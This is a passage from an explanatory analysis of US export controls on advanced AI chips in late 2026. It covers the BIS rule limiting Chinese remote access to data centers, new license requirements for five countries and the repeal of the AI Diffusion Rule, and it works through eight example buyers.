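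The most concrete evidence so far comes from Indonesia. According to Ang, officials raided the office of Megaspeed's subsidiary there in 2026, as part of an inquiry the FBI had requested to trace the company's chips. They found unused server racks with no graphics processors in them, which suggests that nobody ever installed the chips at that site. The chips could be in China or in one of Megaspeed's other data centers. On November 13, Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking with customs officials whether any of the chips brought into Malaysia had left the country and, if so, whether they had left lawfully.

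Singapore and the United States were still investigating in mid-November. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) reports a complaint by Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs that the US Justice Department and the FBI had done little to help its investigations despite repeated requests. The complaint mainly concerned Super Micro, an American server maker that figures in Singapore's inquiry into false declarations about server purchases. The two countries have since agreed to keep communicating about both companies, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026).

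The case became a political scandal on November 8, when news outlets reported an affair between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspect of spying for China. Huang resigned on November 12, and Commerce announced the remote-access rule on November 16. Plans for such a rule predated the scandal. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* described them in late August and said officials were expected to share the rule with industry as soon as September.

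### Why renting a chip was not an export

According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through a grid or cloud was not subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and reaffirmed this in 2014.

Under this reasoning, a company exports a chip when it ships the chip abroad, and exports software when it sends someone a copy or lets them download one. A customer who rents computing power receives neither, so the rental is not an export. BIS took the same view of letting foreigners remotely use software on an American server, as long as they could not download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

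This made little difference when the machines did accounting or weather forecasts, but it mattered much more once training AI models became the most valuable use of a chip. A developer in Beijing can train a model in Malaysia and download the result without owning the chips. Garekar notes that before the new rule, data centers in Southeast Asia could lawfully supply Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent with computing power from chips they could not freely buy. The main limit, which BIS had described in May 2025, was on training models that the provider knew would serve weapons programs or military intelligence.

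BIS's November 2026 rule narrows the 2009 opinion without entirely overturning it, according to Wiley Rein. The license requirement still applies to a transaction in chips, but the seller or owner of the chips must now consider who will use them remotely.

### The license requirement for data centers

The new control is in section 744.24 of the EAR and applies worldwide. A company needs a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced AI chips if it knows they are for a data center that will give companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country access to more than 12 million TPP. The same applies to companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. The control covers 3A090.a and 3A090.b chips, the computers that contain them, and the related ".z" products, software and technology.

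An H100 performs 1,979 trillion dense 8-bit operations a second, so the threshold in H100s is:

12,000,000 ÷ (1,979 × 8) = 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

A data center can let Chinese customers use up to 757 H100s while staying under the 12 million TPP limit. Newer chips have a higher TPP, so the limit covers fewer of them.

| Chip | TPP of each chip | Most chips within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,403 |
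| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 757 |
| GB300 graphics processor | 60,000 | 200 |

The limit applies to the computing power that Chinese customers can use, whatever the size of the data center. A site with 50,000 H100s that rents 500 to a Shanghai company stays below it. TPP measures speed, so the length of the rental doesn't matter. A customer that uses 1,000 H100s for a week exceeds the limit, but one that uses 700 all year does not.

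This limit is low for training. At 16-bit precision and 40 percent of peak speed, 758 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the amount the AI Diffusion Rule used to identify the most advanced models. Smaller clusters can still adapt existing models or run them for customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security wanted to cover running advanced models as well as training them, since both could support weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation.

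The wording leaves some doubt about whether the limit applies to each customer separately or to all of them combined. BIS's explanation refers to computing power for "an entity", which could mean that each customer has its own limit. Morrison Foerster describes the limit as applying to access for Chinese companies, in the plural. If a data center rents 500 H100s to each of two unrelated Chinese developers, it is safely below a per-customer limit but well above a combined one. A cautious operator would add the two together.

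BIS reviews license applications under the new control case by case, but a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary that wants to buy 1,000 H100s still faces a presumption of denial. BIS therefore treats renting more leniently than buying, even when the chips, country and Chinese user are the same. This makes some sense, because a data-center owner can cut off a customer, while BIS would struggle to recover chips from a company that owns them.

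### Linked data centers

The 12 million TPP limit applies to a single data center or to all "linked data centers" together, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting a large order between two linked buildings. Morrison Foerster explains that data centers are linked if a network lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

Suppose a cloud company has one data center in Johor, Malaysia, and another in nearby Singapore. It rents a Beijing developer 600 H100s in Johor, which have a combined TPP of 9.5 million. If it adds 200 in Singapore and the two sites work as one system, the total rises to 12.7 million, which exceeds the limit, so the company needs a license for chips it acquires for this purpose. If the sites work separately, neither exceeds the limit.

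Many cloud companies routinely connect their data centers, so the definition could cover much of their networks. Morrison Foerster suggests that they consider separating the computers that serve Chinese customers from the rest, and that they comment to BIS on the threshold and the counting method.

The definition also leaves a way around the rule. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers and have 7,000 in total, without any provider exceeding the limit. Training one large model on them would be difficult, because the chips have to exchange data constantly. Running a finished model for millions of users would be easier, since each site can answer requests on its own.

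### Chips that change use after the sale

A data center's customers can change long after it buys its chips. If it later starts to supply Chinese companies above the limit, the new control requires the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer to get a license, whether or not they took part in the original purchase.

For example, a German cloud company might have bought 2,000 H100s in 2025 to serve German banks. The sale needed no license under the rules as BIS then enforced them. If the company decides in 2027 to rent 1,000 of the chips to a Chinese developer, it needs a BIS license even though the chips stay in the same racks in Frankfurt, because the EAR treat the new use as an in-country transfer.

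Companies also cannot avoid the new control by putting American chips in a foreign-made product. The EAR usually exempt foreign goods that contain only a small share of controlled American content, but Morrison Foerster explains that companies cannot rely on this exemption if they know the chips are for a use the new control covers.

### Existing customers and the 90-day deadline

Data centers that were already supplying Chinese companies above the limit when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license if they want to continue. The rest of the rule took effect on November 19, apart from a conditional 30-day allowance for some shipments already on their way. Garekar incorrectly reported that the whole rule would start after 90 days.

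Operators that miss the deadline will "face future export restrictions". This penalty is unusual because a company that breaks a license requirement normally faces a fine or prosecution. BIS may have chosen it because its legal authority over existing services is weak. If a data center installed its chips years ago and has served the same Chinese customer ever since, nobody is exporting the chips or putting them to a new use. BIS can still block the operator from getting more chips, which an operator that needs each new generation can't easily ignore.

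BIS also made claims in the rule about whether earlier data-center projects for Chinese customers were legal. Morrison Foerster calls these claims "significant but contestable". Companies that relied on the 2009 opinion could now face questions about rentals that nobody had told them to stop.

### The exemption for recommender systems

The license requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", the programs that choose which products or videos to show each user. BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. Garekar gives TikTok's local operations as an example.

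The exemption depends on what the customer does with the chips. ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, also develops general AI models. It could rent 5,000 H100s in Singapore to recommend videos without triggering the requirement, but renting them to train a chatbot would trigger it. The same chips can do either job, and a customer could quickly switch from one to the other, so the data-center operator has to find out what its customer is running and keep checking. But cloud companies often avoid looking at their customers' work for privacy reasons.

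### Five countries that now need licenses

On November 19, BIS also began requiring a license for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The requirement applies even if the buyer has no connection to China, so it covers a Malaysian university that could previously order H100s without a license.

BIS described the five as countries with a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The smuggling cases and the Megaspeed allegations provide some public support for that description in Southeast Asia, but they do not explain why BIS included Brazil. BIS gave no country-by-country reasons in its summary of the rule.

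The Secretary of Commerce can designate more countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. This lets the department respond if smugglers move their business to another country, such as the Philippines. Any country's license-free access to AI chips, including that of countries in A:5, now also depends partly on the Secretary's judgment of the risk there.

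Companies based in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, do not need these licenses as long as the exporter or other party sending the chips meets the reporting requirements. The reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Amazon can therefore keep adding chips to its Singapore data centers without applying to BIS for a license, while a Singaporean telephone company has to apply.

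The exclusion applies only to American companies. The AI Diffusion Rule would have given companies from 18 allied destinations some of the same advantages. Under the new rule, a Japanese or German company that builds a data center in Malaysia needs a license, just as a Malaysian company does.

The exclusion covers only the five-country requirement, so the separate control on data centers still applies when American companies serve Chinese customers from these sites. It would apply, for example, if Amazon wanted to let Alibaba use 1,000 H100s in Singapore.

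BIS presumes that an advanced logic chip made to another company's design is a controlled data-center chip. The November rule also removes some of the ways chip factories and packaging companies can overcome that presumption when the designer is in a country where AI chip imports require a US license. Those countries now include Singapore and Malaysia, so a young chip company there may find it harder to get an ordinary advanced processor made in Taiwan.

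### What remains of the AI Diffusion Rule

The same rule removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule from the regulations, 18 months after BIS announced that it would. The removed provisions include the worldwide license requirement for 3A090.a chips, several license exceptions and the control on AI model weights. Exporters to Germany no longer have to rely on a press release to ship without a license.

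Morrison Foerster identifies two parts that survive: the license exception for companies that develop, manufacture or store AI chips, and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips. BIS needs that worldwide reach for the new data-center control because most of the chips are made in Taiwan and might otherwise be outside American law when shipped to, for example, a data center in Japan.

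### A:5, A:6 and the UAE after the repeal

With the worldwide requirement gone, the Country Groups again determine most license requirements for AI chips. Morrison Foerster describes the November rule as restoring the earlier requirement for countries in D:1, D:4 and D:5. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) excluded countries that were also in A:5 or A:6 from that requirement. BIS announced no change to this exclusion in its summary of the November rule, so those countries are probably still exempt.

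One later event fits poorly with that reading. Morningstar reported that Israel and Qatar would together get up to 500,000 American chips, which leaves 200,000 for Israel after Qatar's 300,000. Israel is in D:4 but also in A:6, so under that reading its buyers need no license, and Commerce would have little reason to set a limit. The limit could be a diplomatic commitment without a license requirement, or BIS could have narrowed the A:6 exclusion.

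Singapore is in Country Group A:6 but still faces a license requirement because BIS named it individually in section 742.6. The exclusion for A:5 and A:6 countries cancels only requirements that come from a Group D listing, which Singapore does not have. BIS did the same in July, when it promoted the UAE to A:5 but named it in the license requirement for 3A090.b chips.

The July rule left a harder problem for the more powerful 3A090.a chips. BIS had required licenses for unapproved Emirati buyers by continuing to enforce the worldwide requirement, which no longer exists. The UAE is in A:5 and no longer in any D group, so if BIS had restored only the 2023 wording, anyone there could now receive an H100 without a license unless the headquarters test or another restriction applied.

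BIS's reference to the UAE, written for the weaker chips, probably now applies to the stronger ones too. Otherwise a private hospital in Dubai would need a license for a 3A090.b chip but not for Nvidia's best product. Exporters raised a similar possibility about Chinese subsidiaries after BIS suspended the AI Diffusion Rule, and BIS rejected it in its May 2026 guidance. An exporter that wants to supply an unlisted buyer in the UAE would be unwise to assume that the license requirement has disappeared.

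G42, Microsoft and the other approved buyers need no license for the destination on either reading. But the new control on data centers also applies to them, so G42 needs a BIS license before it can use its license-free chips to supply Chinese companies above the limit.

BIS also said it would watch for governments that tolerate evasion of the rule and might respond with import restrictions, new license requirements or "downgrading the country's status in the U.S. export control regime". Since A:5 status also governs access to military parts and other sensitive goods under STA, a government that failed to police its data centers could lose benefits unrelated to AI.

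### Responses in Southeast Asia

In a joint statement on November 16, two Singaporean ministries said that Singapore did not condone companies using their association with the country to get around foreign laws. They said they were studying the rule, talking to affected companies, and exploring with American officials "how to facilitate trusted access for Singapore companies". Two days later, CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026) reported that the governments had agreed to follow up on arrangements for such access.

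The phrase "trusted access" suggests something like the UAE's list of approved buyers, though neither government has published a proposal. Such a list would help established Singaporean companies more than new ones, which have no track record. Debets (2026), in *The opportunity for Singapore in tighter export controls*, expects companies that prepare now to have a head start in securing trusted status.

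Thailand reacted more favorably. Its vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said the government had been prepared for the rule and did not want Thailand to be a hub for sending American goods on to China. She said it would examine data centers more closely. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking industry about the likely effect on investment. Malaysia had begun its customs checks three days before Commerce announced the rule, which suggests its government expected pressure from Washington.

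None of these governments publicly disputed that diversion was a problem. Their main economic concern is that the rule favors American cloud companies. Garekar predicts a two-tier market in Singapore, where Amazon, Microsoft and Google are exempt but local and other non-American operators face strict licensing. She also warns that the crackdown could end the region's data-center boom. That warning seems too strong, because the American companies can keep building and others can apply for licenses. The companies most at risk are local operators that borrowed to build for Chinese customers.

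Data-center companies were still working out their position when the rule appeared. Serene Nah, who runs the Asia-Pacific business of the American operator Digital Realty, stressed to reporters that it was "still an interim rule". Companies have until January 19, 2027 to send comments, and BIS could change the details in response. Even American operators cannot assume they are exempt, because many lease space to tenants who bring their own servers. If the tenant is a Malaysian bank, for example, the bank receives the chips, not the American operator.

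Okun and Viterale (2026) argue in *New US chip rules put pressure on Southeast Asian companies* that companies in Singapore and Malaysia have tried to belong to both the American and Chinese technology systems, and that this is becoming harder. The rule supports their point because an operator with several large Chinese customers must now trace each customer's owners, monitor how much computing power the customer uses and, in some cases, find out what it is used for. Some operators may find it simpler to turn Chinese customers away, even those who would stay below the limit.

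### Responses in Washington

The rule pleased critics of China in Congress. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called it "an important step" in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) and said that America's most advanced AI chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy".

His second remark describes the administration's policy poorly. By May 2026, BIS had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for buyers in China, more than six times Grunewald and Fist's median estimate for a year of smuggling, although the approved chips were not necessarily delivered. A Chinese company might now find it easier to get permission for thousands of H200s in Shanghai than to rent a thousand in Johor from a provider that would rather not deal with BIS.

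In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had ordered and written the rule. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The wording might be a sign of a dispute within the administration over how far to restrict chip sales. It also makes it harder to predict how strictly BIS will apply the rule.

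In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department control remote access directly instead of controlling chips based on who uses them remotely. This would give the restriction a stronger legal basis, especially for chips that data centers installed years ago. The bill would not change any country's Country Group.

How well the rule works will depend on things BIS can't easily observe. Officials can now review most non-American buyers in the five countries before chips leave, which should make it riskier to invent a customer in Malaysia. For data centers elsewhere, BIS relies on operators to identify their customers' owners and report themselves when they need a license. A Chinese developer could still rent through an intermediary that hides its ownership. BIS covered "indirect" access for this reason, but an operator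 breaks the rule only if it knows, or has good reason to know, who is behind the intermediary.

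## Who needs a license in December 2026: the rules applied to eight buyers

In December 2026, a supplier that receives the same AI chip order from eight buyers may need a license for only four of them. In this example, each buyer wants 5,000 of Nvidia's GB300s, counting each graphics processor as one chip. Each order has a combined TPP of 300 million and, by Soliman's ratio for the Gulf projects, would need about 10 megawatts of data-center capacity.

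### Six checks for every order

A favorable result on the country does not settle the matter, because the buyer's owner or customers can still create a license requirement. The supplier therefore works through all six checks:

1. Classify the chip. A GB300 graphics processor has a TPP of 60,000, far above the threshold of 4,800, so it falls under 3A090.a. A server that contains it falls under 4A090.a.
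2. Check the destination. The supplier needs a license for a country in D:1, D:4 or D:5, unless that country is also in A:5 or A:6. It needs one for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. It also needs one for the UAE, unless the recipient and every end user have approval.
3. Check the headquarters of the buyer and of its ultimate parent. If either is in Macau or a D:5 country, the supplier needs a license wherever the buyer operates.
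4. Check the restricted-party lists, including BIS's denial orders and its Entity List.
5. Check the use. The supplier needs a license if it knows that the data center will give companies from Macau or a D:5 country access to more than 12 million TPP, which is 200 GB300s. Weapons and military-intelligence uses can also require one.
6. If any check has produced a license requirement, look for a license exception or an approved-entity listing that removes it. If there is none, apply for a license.

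The last check rarely helps with a GB300, because the exceptions for weaker chips and gaming cards do not cover it. An approved-entity listing in the UAE removes only the license requirement based on destination.

The exclusion for countries in A:5 and A:6 is the least certain part of the procedure. BIS probably kept it in November but did not mention it in its summary of the rule. Whether the Israeli buyer needs a license depends on this exclusion.

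### The affiliates rule is still suspended

Checking restricted-party lists may become harder in January 2027. On September 30, 2025, BIS published a rule that extended Entity List restrictions to companies owned by listed entities. The rule covers any company in which listed entities hold a combined stake of at least 50 percent, directly or indirectly, according to BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025). If one listed company owned 30 percent of a cloud provider and another owned 25 percent, exporters would have to treat the provider as if it were listed.

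The rule also covers companies owned by firms on BIS's Military End-User List or by firms under certain Treasury Department sanctions programs, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Expands Entity List Controls to All Unlisted Foreign Affiliates*.

None of this is in force. BIS suspended the rule for one year in November 2025, and it was due to return automatically when the year ended. Days before then, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension through January 10, 2027. BIS gave no reason in the notice. In *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026), the Taiwanese technology news outlet DIGITIMES linked the extension to the trade truce between Washington and Beijing.

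A supplier that signs a contract in December for delivery in February should therefore find out now who owns the buyer. Unless BIS extends the suspension again, a sale that needed no license at signing could need one at delivery.

The rule would add less for AI chips than for most other goods, because the headquarters test already covers Chinese companies' subsidiaries, whether or not the parent is listed. It would matter more if the listed owner were based outside Macau and the D:5 countries. It could also settle the status of some joint ventures in which two listed Chinese companies together own half the shares but neither is clearly the ultimate parent.

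### The eight answers

The table assumes that no buyer or owner is on a restricted-party list and that all uses are civilian. Only the Singaporean data center has Chinese customers.

| Buyer | License needed? | What decides it | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| German cloud firm | No | Germany is in no D group and is not one of the five named countries | Letting Chinese companies use more than 200 of the chips |
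| German subsidiary of a Chinese company | Yes, with a presumption of denial | The headquarters test | A new ultimate parent based outside Macau and the D:5 countries |
| Swiss or Polish university | No | Neither country is in a D group or among the five | Giving a Chinese institution remote use of more than 200 chips |
| Israeli startup | Probably not | Israel's A:6 listing cancels the requirement that comes from D:4 | A narrower A:6 exclusion, or use in long-range drones or missiles |
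| Humain, Saudi Arabia | Yes | Saudi Arabia is in D:4 and in neither A:5 nor A:6 | Saudi entry into A:5 or A:6 without a separate chip requirement |
| UAE state-owned company not on the approved-entity list | Yes, on the safer reading | The UAE requirement, and the exclusion of state-owned corporations from Supplement No. 8 | Approval by the Secretary of Commerce |
| Microsoft's UAE subsidiary | No | Supplement No. 8, paragraph (c) | An end user without approval |
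| Singaporean data center with Chinese customers | Yes | The five-country requirement and, above 12 million TPP, section 744.24 | An American parent, together with Chinese use of no more than 200 chips |

### Buyers in Germany, Poland and Switzerland

The German cloud firm's order needs neither a license nor a license exception. Polish and Swiss universities don't need either, although the AI Diffusion Rule would have put both countries in its middle tier. This single order would have used 38 percent of either country's three-year allocation.

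The cloud firm's answer changes if it plans to serve Chinese companies on a large scale. Morrison Foerster describes the new control as depending on the data center where the chips will be used. On that wording, if the firm told its supplier that it would rent 300 of the GB300s to a Beijing developer, the supplier would need a license for all 5,000, including those for German banks. The firm could limit the problem by serving the developer from a separate data center not linked to its others.

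The universities' risk comes from research partnerships. The control depends on where an organization is headquartered, so a Chinese doctoral student at the University of Warsaw who uses the cluster for her own research there does not count toward the limit. A Beijing university laboratory would count if it used the cluster remotely as a partner in a joint project. The Bureau of Industry and Security applied the control to an "entity" headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, and "entity" is broad enough to include a university.

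The German subsidiary of a Chinese company needs a license to buy even one GB300. In November, BIS repealed the worldwide requirement that had included the headquarters test for 3A090.a chips, but in the same rule it described the test as a current obligation, so the test still applies to the subsidiary.

The subsidiary's application would face a presumption of denial. The more lenient policy that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adopted in January 2026 would not help, because it covers only certain shipments to China and Macau, and a GB300 is too powerful to qualify. The Chinese parent could instead rent up to 200 GB300s from the German cloud firm without anyone needing a license. For a larger rental, BIS would review an application case by case.

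A change of ownership could remove the license requirement. If the parent instead moved its head office from Shenzhen to Singapore but kept its managers and engineers in China, the requirement might still apply. BIS has not defined "headquartered", so the supplier would have to decide where the company was really headquartered.

### Buyers in Israel and Saudi Arabia

Israel and Saudi Arabia are both in Country Group D:4, the missile list. Israel is also in Country Group A:6, so the Israeli startup probably needs no license, but Saudi Arabia's Humain does.

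It is unclear whether the startup needs a license because Commerce reportedly set a 200,000-chip limit for Israel in November 2026. If BIS enforces that limit through licenses, the startup needs one. A supplier should confirm the current wording of section 742.6 before shipping an order of this size to Israel.

The startup's use of the chips also matters, because Israel's D:4 listing brings the restrictions on long-range rockets and drones that BIS lifted for the UAE in July. These don't affect an Israeli company that trains a model to translate documents, but a supplier needs a license if it knows that its Israeli customer will use the chips to design a long-range drone.

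Humain may already have permission for its order. Commerce's November 2025 approval covered up to 35,000 GB300-equivalents, seven times the size of the order, and Humain had received only some of them when it last announced deliveries. The supplier has to check the unpublished license to see how much of the quantity remains and which sites and customers it covers. If the license doesn't cover the order, the supplier must apply for another, which BIS would review with a presumption of approval under its October 2023 policy.

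Amazon would also need a license to install 5,000 GB300s in Riyadh, because the exemption for companies headquartered in the United States covers only the five countries that BIS named in November. The 2024 program for approved data centers may no longer be an alternative, because BIS did not say in its summary of the November rule whether any part of the program remains in effect.

Adding Saudi Arabia to A:5 would not necessarily remove the license requirement either. When BIS promoted the UAE, it kept a separate requirement for AI chips, and it could do the same for Saudi Arabia.

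### Two buyers in the UAE

Microsoft's subsidiary can receive the 5,000 chips without a license because paragraph (c) of Supplement No. 8 approves Microsoft and its subsidiaries. The approval would not cover servers meant for an unapproved Emirati company, and a subsidiary would lose its approval if Microsoft sold it to such a company.

The state-owned company needs a license, even though its owner does not, because the Federal Register text excludes state-owned corporations from the government's approval. A ministry cannot avoid this by ordering the chips and passing them to the state oil company, since every end user must have approval. A ministry that hires a contractor to run its cluster must also consider whether the contractor counts as an end user.

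This answer is partly an inference, because BIS has repealed the worldwide requirement it used to control the stronger chips in the UAE. A supplier that relied on the repeal to ship GB300s without a license would be taking a large risk.

The company's two practical alternatives to a license application are asking BIS to add it to the approved-entity list and renting computing power from G42 or Microsoft. Renting probably would not make it an end user, because BIS does not treat renting a chip as receiving one.

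### The Singaporean data center

The Singaporean data center needs a license because Singapore is one of the five named countries. It would still need one if it dropped every Chinese customer, though doing so might improve its chances of getting it.

The Chinese customers can create a separate requirement under section 744.24. To see whether they do, the operator has to count the chips they already use. Suppose they rent 700 H100s, and the operator follows the cautious reading of the rule by adding all of them together:

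700 × 15,832 = 11,082,400 TPP already in use

12,000,000 − 11,082,400 = 917,600 TPP remaining

917,600 ÷ 60,000 ≈ 15 GB300s

The operator could give these customers at most 15 of the 5,000 new chips without exceeding the limit. It could give them more if they used the chips only for commercial recommender systems, which BIS exempts.

If the operator had an American parent, the requirement based on location would not apply, but the limit on Chinese customers still would. If the operator was already serving Chinese customers above the limit when BIS published the rule, it also faces the February 2027 deadline.

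### What license-free buyers still have to do

The German cloud firm, the universities, the Israeli startup and Microsoft take on continuing obligations along with their chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires both chip exporters and data centers to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control by people or companies in Macau or a D:5 country. This check is broader than the license requirement. A Chinese investor with 20 percent of a customer's shares would not normally be its ultimate parent, but the data center must find out about the stake to rule that out.

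Checking the company that signs the contract is often not enough. A Mondaq legal commentary on the May 2026 guidance advises exporters to check the headquarters and ultimate parent of both the immediate customer and the end user. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data center in Johor belonging to the Malaysian group YTL. A landlord that checked only its tenant in such an arrangement would miss the Chinese company using the chips. In late November, Malaysia's government was preparing an advisory for data-center operators after the United States took action against entities in the country.

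Buyers also need records that can prove their compliance later. The EAR set a retention period of five years. BIS's averages in the Federal Register are under a minute of work for retaining a record and three minutes for an electronic export filing, but a cloud company's real burden is likely to be much greater. To show that it stayed within the limit on Chinese customers, it would need to record:

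- who owned each customer, and when it last checked
- the greatest amount of computing power that Chinese customers could use at one time
- which of its data centers were linked
- what the chips were running, if it relied on the exemption for recommender systems

Microsoft also has to sign the usual STA statement if it uses that exception for other goods in the UAE, such as thermal cameras for the same building.

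Before selling or moving chips, the owner has to repeat the six checks for the new recipient. If the German cloud firm sells 1,000 used GB300s in 2029 and the rules have not changed, it can send them to the Polish university without a license. It needs a license to sell them to Humain, a Singaporean bank or a private hospital in Dubai. It also needs one to sell them to a Chinese company's subsidiary in the same German city, because that sale is an in-country transfer. Sending broken servers to a repair shop in Malaysia also requires a license unless an exception applies.

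A buyer can also come to need a license without selling or moving anything. Suppose the cloud firm rents 1,000 GB300s to a French software company, which a Chinese group then buys. The customer now has a Chinese ultimate parent and uses five times the permitted computing power. The cloud firm must get a license or reduce the customer's access, so its contracts should require customers to report changes of ownership and allow the firm to suspend service.

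Approvals can also lapse between order and delivery. G42's listing expires on April 6, 2027, unless BIS acts. If the listing lapsed, a supplier that had agreed in December 2026 to deliver chips to G42 monthly until the summer would need a license for deliveries after that date.

Companies that help others evade the November rule risk a fine, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has warned that it may also put foreign companies on the Entity List or temporarily prohibit exports to them. A company that discovers a past violation can report itself under section 764.5 of the EAR, a procedure BIS cited in its May 2026 guidance. According to the Mondaq commentary, that reference may be a sign that BIS will look more closely at old transactions.
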